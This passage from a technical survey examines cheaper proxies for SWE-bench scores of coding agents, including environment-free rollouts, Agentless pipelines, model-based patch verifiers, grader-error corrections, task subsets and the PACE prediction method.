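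The likely explanation is that a model learns a routine from its training rollouts. Ludwig and colleagues describe the standard OpenHands instructions, which have the agent read the issue, run the code, write a test, make the fix and test again. A model trained on thousands of these rollouts will probably keep trying to run code in an environment that can't run it. Each attempt uses up a turn and returns an error about a missing library, and the model has had little practice at checking a fix just by reading the code. Dockerless-SFT-9B learned from rollouts where these commands mostly failed and the agent had to work without them.

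Instructions alone don't reliably stop a model from trying to run code. Ludwig and colleagues told Qwen3-Coder-480B not to run code when they collected environment-free rollouts from it, but they still had to discard 35% of the rollouts because the model tried. They warn that such attempts can send the agent into an endless loop.

Results from their own models support the same explanation. SWE-Hero-32B was trained on 300,000 rollouts without execution, then on 13,000 with it. When it could not run code, it lost only 4.5 points on Verified and 1.9 on Multilingual. A 14-billion-parameter version scored 0.9 points higher on Multilingual without running code.

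In the Dockerless table, Qwen3.5-9B and the two Dockerless models lose 14% to 15% of their combined score over the three benchmarks when they can't run the code, while Env-SFT-9B and SWE-Lego-8B lose 18% to 20%. Environment-free training doesn't seem to have made the Dockerless models less dependent on environments than Qwen3.5-9B, the model they started from, but training with environments made Env-SFT-9B more dependent on them.

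Compilers may partly explain why the largest change came on Multilingual. In languages such as Rust and C, a compiler translates the program before it runs and reports many mistakes in the process. Zeng and colleagues compared Env-SFT-9B with Dockerless-SFT-9B by language, in full runs on all three benchmarks. Env-SFT-9B led by 7.0 points on Rust and 13.3 on C, while the two were within 2.5 points of each other on Python, Go, JavaScript, Java and PHP. The researchers suggest that Env-SFT-9B had learned to use the compiler's messages, although they don't treat two languages as proof. If they are right, an environment-free rollout removes the feedback that gave Env-SFT-9B its lead in those languages.

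### From a single answer to Agentless

The other, older way of removing execution also removes the agent. When Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023, they used a search program to pick files that looked relevant to the issue. The model received those files with the issue and wrote a patch in one answer. If the search missed the right file, the model could not look for it.

Researchers still use single answers to study one step in isolation. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) describes a set-up for the 71 Verified tasks whose gold patch changes more than one file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets one chance to write its edits, plus up to two retries if they do not match the text of the files, and the real tests grade the patch. The researchers first check that the prompt contains every line that the gold patch removes. This fairly tests how well a model writes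 a fix, but the model does not have to find the right lines, which is a large part of the original task.

Agentless, the locate-and-repair pipeline from 2024, often runs tests to choose between patches, despite its reputation for avoiding execution. But the model cannot decide for itself to run something, look at the result and try a different approach. *Kimi-Dev* relies even more on tests. Its model plays two roles, fixing the bug and writing tests. The tests go where the project would normally keep them, whereas earlier versions of Agentless mostly put a single test file in the project's top folder.

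These variations make "Agentless" a loose label. Wizwand's *Code Evaluation on SWE Verified Agentless*, a page that collects published scores, lists Nemotron-Cascade, a 14-billion-parameter model, at 43.1% normally and 53.8% with extra computation for each task. That gap of more than 10 points is as large as many of the losses from removing the environment.

### Models scored both ways

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Moonshot AI, 2025) has the best set of paired scores, covering six models on Verified in an Agentless and an agentic setting. In the Agentless setting, each model produced a single patch and ran no tests. In the agentic setting, each had a command line, a file editor and one attempt at each task.

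| Model | Agentless | As an agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 53.0% | 72.5% | +19.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% | +14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2% | 72.7% | +22.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 54.6% | +13.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.4% | 34.4% | −5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 36.6% | 38.8% | +2.2 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.77, but much of it comes from the gap between the three strong models and the three weaker ones. Within the top group, Kimi K2 scores slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4 with Agentless but 6.9 points lower as an agent. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3-0324 also swap ranks. Scores span 16 points with Agentless, compared with 38 when the models run as agents, so small errors are more likely to change the order.

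Some of these differences have other causes. Moonshot took the two agentic Claude scores from Anthropic's publications, and Anthropic may have used a more favourable scaffold. All of the models ran without extended reasoning before answering. DeepSeek reports a score of 45.4% for V3-0324 as an agent, which NVIDIA reprints on its page for a later DeepSeek model. That is 6.6 points higher than Moonshot's figure and would raise the benefit of acting as an agent from 2.2 points to 8.8 for this model.

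A reasoning model's ranking can change much more. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scores 57.6% with Agentless according to Wizwand, higher than any model in Moonshot's table, but only 44.6% in the agent results that NVIDIA reprints, which would put it 21 points behind Kimi K2. These scores come from different testers, and R1 could reason at length while the other models could not. Still, R1's better result with Agentless makes sense, because a fixed pipeline consists of a few hard questions that the model can think about one at a time. That suits a model that reasons well but has had little practice with tools.

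Small models from before the shift to agent training also score higher with the Agentless pipeline than in OpenHands. Wizwand lists Qwen3-14B at 27.4% and Qwen3-8B at 20.5% with Agentless, while Ludwig and colleagues list them at 17.3% and 7.6% in OpenHands. The pipeline handles planning that models like these would do badly by themselves.

Agentless removes both execution and the freedom to choose the next step, as Lin and colleagues point out, so the 14 to 22 points that the stronger models gain over it don't show how much each contributes. Environment-free rollouts remove only execution, and with them large models mostly lose between 3 and 14 points. The models differ between the studies, but the freedom to open another file or revise an earlier edit probably accounts for a good part of the points lost with a fixed pipeline.

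### Which comparisons hold up

Comparing models in pairs gives a rough idea of how often removing the environment reverses their order. The Dockerless study reports scores in both settings for seven small models, including SWE-Gym-7B and SWE-Dev-7B, and Ludwig and colleagues' table adds four more. Across all their benchmarks this makes 75 pairs, six of which reverse without the environment. In four of the six, the models were less than 2 points apart in the full runs. The other two gaps were 7.0 points, between Env-SFT-9B and its base model, and 9.1 points, between Qwen3-Coder-Next and SWE-Hero-32B.

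Both large reversals involve training. Env-SFT-9B had practised with environments, and SWE-Hero-32B mostly without them. A developer can therefore trust an environment-free comparison more when two versions of a model had the same kind of agent training, for example when only the amount of data has changed. Such a comparison is least suitable for deciding whether training with execution is worthwhile, because it removes the conditions in which that training helps.

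Moonshot's table has only 15 pairs of models, and the fixed pipeline reverses the order of three. The largest gap it reverses is 6.9 points, but adding DeepSeek-R1-0528 produces reversals of 10 points or more against four of the six models. Even a large lead under Agentless may therefore be weak evidence of how two models compare when one reasons at length and the other has learned to work as an agent. The pipeline is safer for comparing models of the same type, or for tracking a model that users will run in the same pipeline.

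Neither proxy can reliably rank the current leaders on Verified. The top five scores range from 95.0% to 97.0%, and even GPT-5.4, which lost the least of any large model in the Dockerless study, dropped at least 3 points. The order of two leading models would be meaningful only if both lost almost exactly the same amount. The gap is wider on Pro, where 11 points separate Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but none of these studies tested a model that strong when it could not run the code.

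## How much is lost when a model grades the patch instead of the tests?

Replacing the tests with a verifier changes only the verdict on the agent's patch. On Django's username bug, a verifier might wrongly reject a patch that uses `\A` where the gold patch uses `^`, or wrongly accept one that fixes only the ASCII validator class.

### What each grader sees

The simplest verifier reads the patch once and gives a verdict. Zeng and colleagues tested four general-purpose models this way, including GPT-5.4. Each received the issue, the gold patch and the agent's patch, and output 1 for solved or 0 for unsolved. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, instead trained a verifier that reads the agent's whole trajectory, meaning every command, output and edit, and answers YES or NO. SWE-RM doesn't need the gold patch, but it does need a long context window. A version limited to 32,000 tokens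 could score only 12.5% of the trajectories, while a 128,000-token version could score 99.5%.

Dockerless adds a search of the repository. It uses the issue and the gold patch to write two to four questions about where the fix belongs, what the code should do, which tests would confirm it and what else might break. For the username bug, one question might be whether any other class uses the same pattern. A separate sub-agent takes each question, searches the repository with read-only commands, and returns a short answer with the relevant lines of code. The main model then reads the issue, both patches and the answers, and outputs one token, 1 for correct or 0 for wrong.

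Dockerless turns this verdict into a graded score using logits, the raw numbers a model computes for each possible token before choosing one. If ℓ₁ is the logit for "1" and ℓ₀ the logit for "0", the score is

r = e^ℓ₁ / (e^ℓ₀ + e^ℓ₁)

Equal logits give 0.5, and a lead of 2 for "1" gives 0.88.

SWE-World simulates the tests as well as the output of the project's code. Once the agent submits, a second model, the reward model, replaces the test runner. It writes a report predicting which tests will pass, then gives a 1 or a 0 by the benchmark's all-or-nothing rule. Its input includes the gold patch, the hidden tests, and a bug summary that another model wrote after reading both.

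| Grader | Gold patch | Hidden tests | Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model as judge | Yes | No | No |
| SWE-RM | No | No | Only what appears in the trajectory |
| Dockerless | Yes | No | Yes, read-only |
| SWE-World's reward model | Yes | Yes | Only the code in its prompt |

Of these four, only SWE-RM could judge a fix for a bug that nobody has fixed yet. This matters a great deal if the verifier also helps to choose the patch, but not for grading a benchmark, where every task comes with a gold patch.

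SWE-World reports that its 32-billion-parameter agent resolves 55.0% of Verified with one attempt per task and 68.2% with eight. The reward model grades each of the eight attempts three times, and the real tests then grade the attempt with the highest average, so 68.2% is a real resolve rate for the chosen patches. But the reward model's prompt contains the gold patch and the hidden tests, and the paper describes no other prompt for choosing between attempts, so the selection relied on the answer. Two verifiers that score only the trajectory reached 59.4% and 59.6% with eight attempts, which is probably closer to what the agent could achieve on a new bug. Even the 55.0% may be slightly too high if the predicted output leaked hints about the fix.

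The predicted output was still a poor substitute for real output. MiniMax-M2.1 resolved 68.4% of Verified with real output, 60.2% with output from the larger of Sun and colleagues' two predictors, and 55.2% with output from the smaller. Its successor, MiniMax-M2.5, lost 10.7 points when Ludwig and colleagues ran it without an environment. The set-ups differ, but these results don't show that simulated output is much better than none.

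### How well verifiers tell right from wrong

Researchers often rate verifiers by AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the verifier scores a randomly chosen correct patch higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

Zeng and colleagues measured AUC on 500 patches for Verified tasks and 276 for Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which covers several programming languages. In both sets, half the patches had passed the official tests and half had failed.

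| Verifier | Verified | Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Dockerless | 81.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 75.9 | 59.5 |
| GLM-5 as judge | 73.2 | 62.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 as judge | 70.7 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge | 69.4 | 58.5 |
| DeepSWE Verifier | 66.7 | 62.9 |
| R2E-Gym Verifier | 64.3 | 55.1 |
| SWE-Gym Verifier | 61.0 | 53.7 |
| OpenHands Critic | 48.6 | 52.2 |

Dockerless leads on both sets, but the comparison with the judges is not quite equal, because a judge that answers only 0 or 1 ties on many pairs and gets half credit for each, while a graded score can break those ties. The repository search may also matter less than the design suggests. Dockerless scored 78.3 on Verified with no questions, 81.0 with four and 79.6 with six. With 250 patches of each kind, the standard error of each figure is about 2 points, so the gain from searching could be mostly noise.

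A purely textual comparison can undervalue a working patch, as happened with a matplotlib issue about the colour of a text label on an axis. The agent's patch passed the tests, but it put the fix in a one-line condition where the gold patch introduced a helper variable. The two patches had a text similarity of only 0.468, and the DeepSWE Verifier scored the agent's patch at 0.035. Dockerless scored it at 0.996 after its sub-agents confirmed that the fix covered both the x-axis and the y-axis. Whether a similarity of 0.468 leads to rejection depends on the cut-off. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026), the best cut-off for classifying patches by text similarity was 0.4, which would have accepted this patch if the two similarity measures are comparable.

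Ugare and Chandra give an example of the opposite error. In the task django-13670, Django formats two-digit years wrongly for dates before the year 1000. One attempted fix reads:

```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
```

A model that read only the patch wrongly judged it equivalent to a working fix. It assumed the patch called Python's built-in `format`, which would turn the year 476 into "0476", whose last two characters are the correct "76". But the patched file defines its own `format`, which expects a date and crashes when given a number, so running the code once would have exposed the mistake.

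To prevent such assumptions, Ugare and Chandra had the verifier fill in a template. It had to state what each patch changes, trace what every relevant test would do under each, and only then conclude whether the results would match. It could search the repository but not run the project's code. They tested it on 200 patches that an agent had written for Verified tasks, half of them correct:

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
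|---|---|---|
| One answer, patches and issue only | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One answer, plus the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Free search of the repository | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Search with the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

The 93% is the strongest result for grading without execution, but the verifier had unusual help because it could read both the gold patch and the hidden tests. Letting Opus 4.5 search the repository improved its accuracy very little until the template required it to follow the code, which took about twice as many steps. On 170 pairs of patches that Ugare and Chandra chose to be hard to tell apart, accuracy with the template was 88.8%. Opus 4.5 recognised 93.0% of the equivalent pairs but only 82.9% of the others, so it was more likely to accept a patch that fails than to reject one that passes.

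Verifiers that don't see the gold patch seem to do worse, though the test sets differ, which limits the comparison. SWE-RM's AUC on Verified was between 74.8 and 78.3, depending on which of three models produced the rollouts. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter verifier to judge trajectories and explain its verdicts. Its accuracy was 57% before training, 66% after learning from examples and 78% after reinforcement learning.

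### Why a good AUC does not give a good resolve rate

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a verifier gives every correct patch a score between 0.3 and 0.4 and every wrong patch a score below 0.3. Its AUC is a perfect 100, but a developer who accepts patches above 0.5 would report a resolve rate of zero.

Shum and colleagues observed a milder form of this when they varied the ratio of correct to wrong trajectories in their verifier's training data. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the verifier's scores and the share of patches that are correct at each score. The verifier trained on two correct trajectories for every wrong one had an AUC of 75.5 and a calibration error of 12 points on rollouts by Qwen3-Coder-Max. When it was trained on eight wrong trajectories for every correct one, its AUC fell only to 73.8, but its calibration error rose to 54 points.

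A well-calibrated verifier doesn't need the cut-off, because the average of its scores estimates the resolve rate directly. That estimate is off by at most the verifier's calibration error. For the final SWE-RM, the error is 4.7 points on Qwen3-Coder-Max's rollouts and 8.0 points on those of a weaker model, OpenHands-LM-32B. For the older SWE-Gym Verifier, it is 28.3 points on Qwen3-Coder-Max's rollouts. These limits hold only for the rollouts Shum and colleagues tested, and a new model's rollouts could be harder to judge.

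Choosing between attempts is a different skill from grading them. SWE-RM raised Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6% on Verified by picking the best of 32 attempts without the gold patch. But two early versions of the verifier improved an agent's score by 4.7 and 4.5 points, even though their AUCs differed by 9.5 points. One likely reason is that choosing only requires comparing attempts at the same task. Shum and colleagues calculate AUC across all tasks, so a verifier can raise it just by giving higher scores to attempts at easy tasks.

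### The formula for grader error

A verifier's effect on a resolve rate depends on three quantities. Let p be the true rate, t the share of correct patches that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong patches that it accepts. The observed rate q is then

q = p·t + (1 − p)·f

The first term counts correct patches that the verifier accepts, and the second counts wrong ones that it accepts. If t = 0.85 and f = 0.25, a model that truly resolves 60% of tasks scores 0.51 + 0.10 = 61%, and one that truly resolves 70% scores 0.595 + 0.075 = 67%. Both scores are close to the true rates, but the gap between the models shrinks from 10 points to 6.

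Rearranging the formula shows why:

q = f + (t − f)·p

The measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by t − f, which is 0.6 here. The two kinds of error cancel at a true score of 62.5%, so the verifier overestimates scores below that point and underestimates scores above it. A developer who checked the verifier on only one model, with a score near 62.5%, would conclude that it was almost perfect.

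SWE-World's figures show that a reward model's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how much is lost when it replaces the tests. Sun and colleagues compared four reward models with real test results on Verified and published each model's accuracy, the share of correct patches it accepted, and the share of accepted patches that were correct. The value of f can be calculated from these three figures, and the last two columns of the table apply the formula.

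| Reward model | Accuracy | t | f | A true 60% appears as | A true 80% appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-World, 72 billion parameters | 77.0% | 0.81 | 0.27 | 59% | 70% |
| GLM-4.7 | 76.8% | 0.84 | 0.31 | 63% | 73% |
| SWE-World, 32 billion parameters | 75.4% | 0.77 | 0.27 | 57% | 67% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.0% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 71% | 80% |

The four grading models' accuracies are within 3 points of each other, but an agent that truly resolves 60% of tasks would score anywhere from 57% to 71% depending on the grader. MiniMax-M2.1 is the least accurate of the four, yet it is the only one that scores an 80% agent correctly, because at that rate it accepts about as many bad patches as it rejects good ones. With any of the four, a true gap of 20 points between two agents shrinks to about 10.

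Near the top of Verified, the observed rate depends mostly on t, because there are few wrong patches to accept. If Ugare and Chandra's verifier made both kinds of error 7% of the time, models at 97% and 95% would appear at 90.4% and 88.7%. Their order would hold only if the verifier accepted almost the same share of each model's correct patches. If it accepted 93% of the stronger model's and 95% of the weaker model's, the order would reverse.

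### Correcting the score, and when that fails

If t and f are known, a developer can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

In the example above, an observed 67% gives (0.67 − 0.25) / 0.6 = 70%, the true rate. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model-graded tests, with t and f estimated from a calibration set, a sample of answers whose correct labels are known. For SWE-bench, the labels would come from running the tests on some of the patches.

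The correction becomes unstable when t and f are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. When t − f is 0.6, a 3-point error in the observed rate becomes a 5-point error in the corrected rate, and when t − f is 0.2, it becomes a 15-point error. If the observed rate happens to fall below f, the corrected rate is negative.

A worse problem arises when t and f differ between models. Suppose two models both resolve 60% of tasks, and the verifier accepts 85% of the correct patches from each. It accepts 25% of the first model's wrong patches but 40% of the second's, which look more convincing. The raw scores are 61% and 67%. Correcting both with the first model's t and f gives 60% and 70%, which widens a false gap from 6 points to 10.

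*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found that, on Verified, model judges were more likely to accept patches that had failed the official tests when those patches came from stronger agents. Three models judged patches for 250 tasks from 35 public submissions, all of which used mini-SWE-agent, and the trend held after Li accounted for differences between tasks. It also appeared among eight OpenHands configurations, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between an agent's ability and the share of its failed patches that the judges accepted. Some of these acceptances may have been right, since the official tests sometimes fail a correct patch and Li had no human review to settle such cases. They still count as errors for a developer trying to predict the official score.

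Li also tried calibrating on an agent's old version and applying the correction to the new one, but this raised the error in the estimated difference between versions from 3.8 points to 19.5. Uncorrected scores were safer but still unreliable. The judges' rankings of the agents correlated with the test-based rankings at 0.71 to 0.79. In 8 of 60 comparisons between an old and a new version, the judge's scores showed a clear improvement that the test results could not confirm.

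The difference between models can be large enough to reverse a comparison, in practice as well as in theory. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with exam questions from multiple subjects, not code. On biology questions, one judge had a t − f of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same calibration for both models made the truly better one look clearly worse. Fiedler therefore advises measuring t and f for each model before sharing a calibration between them, which reduces the labelling effort saved by sharing.

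### Tests written by a model

A model can also do part of the grading while the tests still run in a container. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu et al., 2026) introduces a judge that works out the requirements from the issue and the gold patch, reviews the agent's code against them, and then runs tests and interprets the logs. Another option is to have a model write the tests. This still requires containers, but it could help with projects that build properly and have too few tests.

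In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well tests written by coding agents grade patches. They chose 619 tasks, more than half from SWE-bench Pro, and collected 82,579 agent-written patches for them. About a third of the patches had passed the official tests. The researchers then had coding agents write new tests for each issue and ran these on the original code, the gold patch and all the collected patches.

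The usual check on a new test is whether it fails on the old code and passes on the gold patch. The best set-up by Lu and colleagues' main measure was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose tests met this standard on 59.29% of tasks. On only 9.21% of tasks, the tests also accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one. This second standard is strict because a typical task has about 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones, and misjudging a single patch counts as failure. Lu and colleagues had also removed the tasks that test-writing agents found easy.

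The average results are more useful for predicting a resolve rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of correct ones. In the formula, t is about 0.50 and f is at most 0.11, so an agent that truly resolves 80% of tasks would score about 42%. Claude Opus 5's tests were fully right on fewer tasks (7.11%), but they accepted 66.8% of correct patches and rejected 85.9% of wrong ones. The same agent would score about 56% on them, and differences between agents would shrink to about 53% of their true size, compared with 39% under Sol's tests. Opus 5's tests are therefore better for this purpose, although Opus 5 ranks lower on Lu and colleagues' main measure.

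Many of the mistakes come from details that the issue leaves open. In one task, the Caddy web server failed to start if its default setting listed more than one network address. The issue mentions neither the order of the addresses nor an error message for an empty list. GPT-5.6 Sol's test passed the standard check, but it ignored the order, which the official tests check, and required the error message, which they do not. As a result, the test accepted only 49.1% of the correct patches for this task and rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones.

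Benchmarks differ in how much their issues leave unspecified, and t and f differ too. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted 79.2% of correct patches on tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual but only 34.3% on tasks from DeepSWE, a newer set of long programming tasks. A developer who measured t on SWE-bench Multilingual and used it to correct DeepSWE scores would greatly underestimate every agent's true resolve rate.

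## Can fewer tasks, or other tests, predict the full score?

Running a subset of the tasks is the closest proxy for the full benchmark, because the choice of tasks is the only new source of error. A different test is much cheaper to run, but the developer then has to work out how its scores relate to SWE-bench scores. This requires *calibration models*, which have results on both.

### How far off a subset can be

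Suppose a model resolves a share p of all tasks, and a developer runs n of them, chosen at random. The subset's score will typically miss p by about one standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the standard error is √(0.16 / 50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. About 95% of random subsets give a score within two standard errors of the full score, so a model that resolves 80% of all the tasks could score 70% or 90% on a subset.

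| Tasks | Standard error at 80% | Standard error at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 500 (all of Verified) | 1.8 points | 1.0 points |
| 731 (public part of Pro) | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |

Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Full runs have an error in this table because the formula treats the benchmark itself as a sample from a much larger pool of similar issues. A developer who only wants to predict the full run's score can multiply the error by √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of tasks run and N is the number in the whole set. For Verified, that gives an error of 5.4 points with 50 tasks, 1.8 with 250 and zero with 500. Variation between repeated runs of the same model adds to these errors.

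Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* is a public leaderboard for a 50-task subset. A three-task (6-point) gap between two models on it is about one standard error, which is weak evidence that the higher-scoring model is better.

The formula applies only if the tasks are chosen at random. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, counted 231 Django tasks among Verified's 500. A random subset of 50 would contain about 23 of them, but a subset with equal numbers from each of the 12 repositories would contain about four. The two subsets could give quite different scores. Taking tasks from the top of the list is also risky. Lin and colleagues tested agents on the first 100 tasks of Verified. If the list was in alphabetical order, they all came from Django and astropy, an astronomy library.

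### Comparing two models on the same tasks

A subset is better for comparing two models than for estimating the score of either, provided that both attempt the same tasks. If the subset happens to be easy, both scores rise and the difference hardly changes. Let u be the share of tasks that only the first model solves and v the share that only the second solves. The standard error of the difference is then

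√((u + v − (u − v)²) / n)

Tasks that both models solve, or that both fail, don't contribute to u or v. In Lin and colleagues' test, Claude Code solved nine of the 100 tasks only with execution and six only without it. The standard error of that 3-point difference is 3.9 points. It would have been 6.7 points if each condition had used a separate set of 100 tasks.

Sharing tasks helps because agents mostly find the same tasks hard. Stanford's AIMS Lab collected results for 134 systems on all 500 Verified tasks and fitted a Rasch model, which gives each system one number for ability, θ, and each task one number for difficulty, z. The probability that a system solves a task is

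p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

The lab fitted the model to 80% of the 67,000 results and used it to predict the rest. The AUC was 94.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing. It is this high partly because the data include both weak and strong systems, but one difficulty value per task still captures most of what makes tasks differ.

A developer can use an older model's results to better estimate a new model's full score from a subset of tasks. Suppose the older model resolved 80% of all 500 tasks but 84% of the 50 in the subset. The subset is therefore slightly easier than the full set, at least for that model. If the new model scores 86% on the same 50 tasks, a better estimate of its full score is 86 − 84 + 80 = 82%. This works well only when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

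A random subset of Verified contains very few tasks that distinguish the top models. Claude Opus 5 fails 15 of the 500 tasks and Claude Fable 5 fails 25. If Fable 5 fails every task that Opus 5 fails, only ten tasks separate them. A random 50-task subset has about a 35% chance of containing none of those ten, in which case the two models would get identical scores.

Some researchers therefore choose tasks that separate models well. Song and colleagues mention several such methods, including tinyBenchmarks. These methods rely on difficulty estimates or similar statistics. The raw score on such a subset no longer resembles the full score, so a developer must convert it with a formula fitted to earlier models. If different tasks are hard for a new model, the conversion will be wrong.

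### Leaving out tasks that do not run

Many evaluators drop tasks because the containers don't work on their machines. Epoch AI leaves out 16 Verified tasks, mostly because a test needs internet access or the old code conflicts with the listed library versions. It notes that OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and that Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Anthropic later fixed the problems and ran all 500.

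Unlike sampling error, this error has a direction. If d is the share of tasks left out, then

reported score − full score = d × (score on the tasks kept − score on the tasks left out)

For Epoch AI's 16 excluded tasks, d is 3.2%, so the score could be at most 3.2 points too high, and only for a model that solved every other task and none of the 16. The real effect is probably tiny. Without those tasks, GPT-5 Mini's public result would change from 59.9% to 59.8%, and models had solved 11 of the 16 in at least one earlier run each. With 477 tasks, the limit rises to 4.6 points.

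The bias can be much larger for a lab that gets only part of the benchmark working. Suppose it drops 150 of the 500 tasks, and its model would have scored 15 points lower on them than on the rest. The reported score is then 4.5 points too high, and running the remaining tasks more often won't reduce the error. Such a gap is plausible if the projects that are hard to install also have harder bugs. Counting the broken tasks as failures makes the score too low instead, by 24 points if the model would have solved 80% of them.

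### Predicting Verified from other tests

PACE, the method from Song and colleagues' 2026 paper, predicts a model's Verified score without running any Verified tasks. The calibration set has 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their Verified scores come from the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that uses the same scaffold for every model. The researchers also tested the models on 19 ordinary benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, planning, short programs and questions about images. This produced a table with a row for each of the 14 models and a column for each of the 44,238 questions.

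They then looked for the 100 questions that best predict the Verified score, using two criteria. The first is relevance, which they measured by the rank correlation ρᵢ between the models' results on question i and their Verified scores, ignoring its sign. A question that stronger models usually get wrong can therefore be as useful as one they usually get right.

The second criterion combines relevance with how informative a question is in general. Singular value decomposition summarises the whole table with a few underlying factors, one of which might be overall ability. The leverage hᵢ measures how much question i contributes to those factors, and the criterion ranks questions by hᵢ × |ρᵢ|. Some of the 100 places go to the questions ranked highest by relevance alone, and the rest go to those ranked highest by this product.

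The prediction itself is a weighted sum:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

Here xⱼ is the model's score on the j-th selected question and wⱼ is that question's weight. With so few models and 100 weights, many different sets of weights would fit the data perfectly. Song and colleagues narrow the choice by reducing the answers to a few factors and penalising large weights. To allow for sampling error in the Verified scores, they redraw Verified's tasks at random 300 times, with repeats, recalculate every model's score each time, and fit the weights to all the results together. The final prediction averages two such regressions, one for each set of questions.

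To test the method, they left out one model, chose the questions and weights using the other 13, and predicted the missing score. They repeated this for all 14 models. Testing on left-out models is essential because luck alone could produce a set of questions that seems to predict scores well. Thirteen models can answer a right-or-wrong question in 2¹³ = 8,192 patterns. If every answer were a coin toss, each pattern would appear about five times among 44,238 questions. About 130 questions would perfectly separate the better models from the worse ones, because either only the better models or only the worse ones answered correctly, but none of these questions would help predict a new model's score.

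| Benchmark | Mean error | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 points | 0.67 | 78.5% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 points | 0.89 | 85.4% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.12 points | 0.89 | 90.1% |
| GAIA | 5.77 points | 0.79 | 83.3% |

SWE-bench Multimodal has issues that include images, SWT-Bench has agents write tests, and GAIA has questions that require web research. The paper's main claims are averages over the four benchmarks: an error under 4 points, a correlation above 0.80 and about 85% of pairs in the right order. For Verified, the error is much lower than the average, but the correlation and the share of pairs in the right order are both the lowest of the four.

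### Is an error of 2 points good?

PACE's error of 2.09 points is weak evidence that the method works, because the 14 models' scores were so close that almost any sensible guess would have done well. OpenHands describes only a small gap on Verified between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek V3.2. The closeness of the scores matters even though a random subset of Verified would need about 180 tasks to match PACE's error for models that score around 75%.

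The natural baseline is to guess that a new model will score the average of the others. Song and colleagues don't report this baseline's error, but their other figures allow an estimate. In an ordinary regression, the typical error is √(1 − r²) times the real scores' typical distance from their average, where r is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between predicted and real scores. When they fitted PACE to all 14 models, its mean error on Verified was 1.34 points and r was 0.87. This implies that the models' typical distance from the average was about 1.34 / 0.49 = 2.7 points. Guessing the average of the other 13 models would give an error of about 2.9 points.

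Willison's figures from February 2026, which come from a different scaffold, are consistent with this. They include several of the same models, which scored between about 71% and 77%, so guessing 74% for each would be wrong by at most about 3 points. PACE's set also includes Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Coder, older models that probably scored lower, so its full range is wider.

PACE therefore reduces the error from roughly 2.9 points to 2.1, or by a little over a quarter. This improvement is much smaller than "within 2 points" suggests. By the same measure, always guessing the average is about as accurate as running 100 real tasks, which would give a mean error of 3.1 points. But guessing the same score for every model cannot show which one is better, while running the same 100 tasks on each would show at least the large differences.

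The paper's comparison methods make the same point. Lasso and ridge regression choose the questions and weights in a single step.

| Method, on Verified | Mean error | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 2.09 points | 0.67 | 78.5% |
| PACE without the 300 redrawn scores | 2.75 points | 0.39 | – |
| Ridge | 2.71 points | 0.66 | 70.9% |
| Lasso | 2.82 points | 0.15 | 72.0% |

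Lasso's predictions barely correlate with the real scores, and its error of 2.82 points is about what always predicting the average score would give. When it was fitted to all 14 models, its error on them was 0.00 points, so it had overfitted. Averaged over all four benchmarks, Lasso with its strongest penalty had an error of 7.49 points and a correlation of 0.00, which suggests that it was predicting something close to the average every time. The √(1 − r²) calculation, applied to all four benchmarks, gives an error of 7.0 points for such predictions, so the corresponding estimate of 2.9 points for Verified is probably about right, or slightly low.

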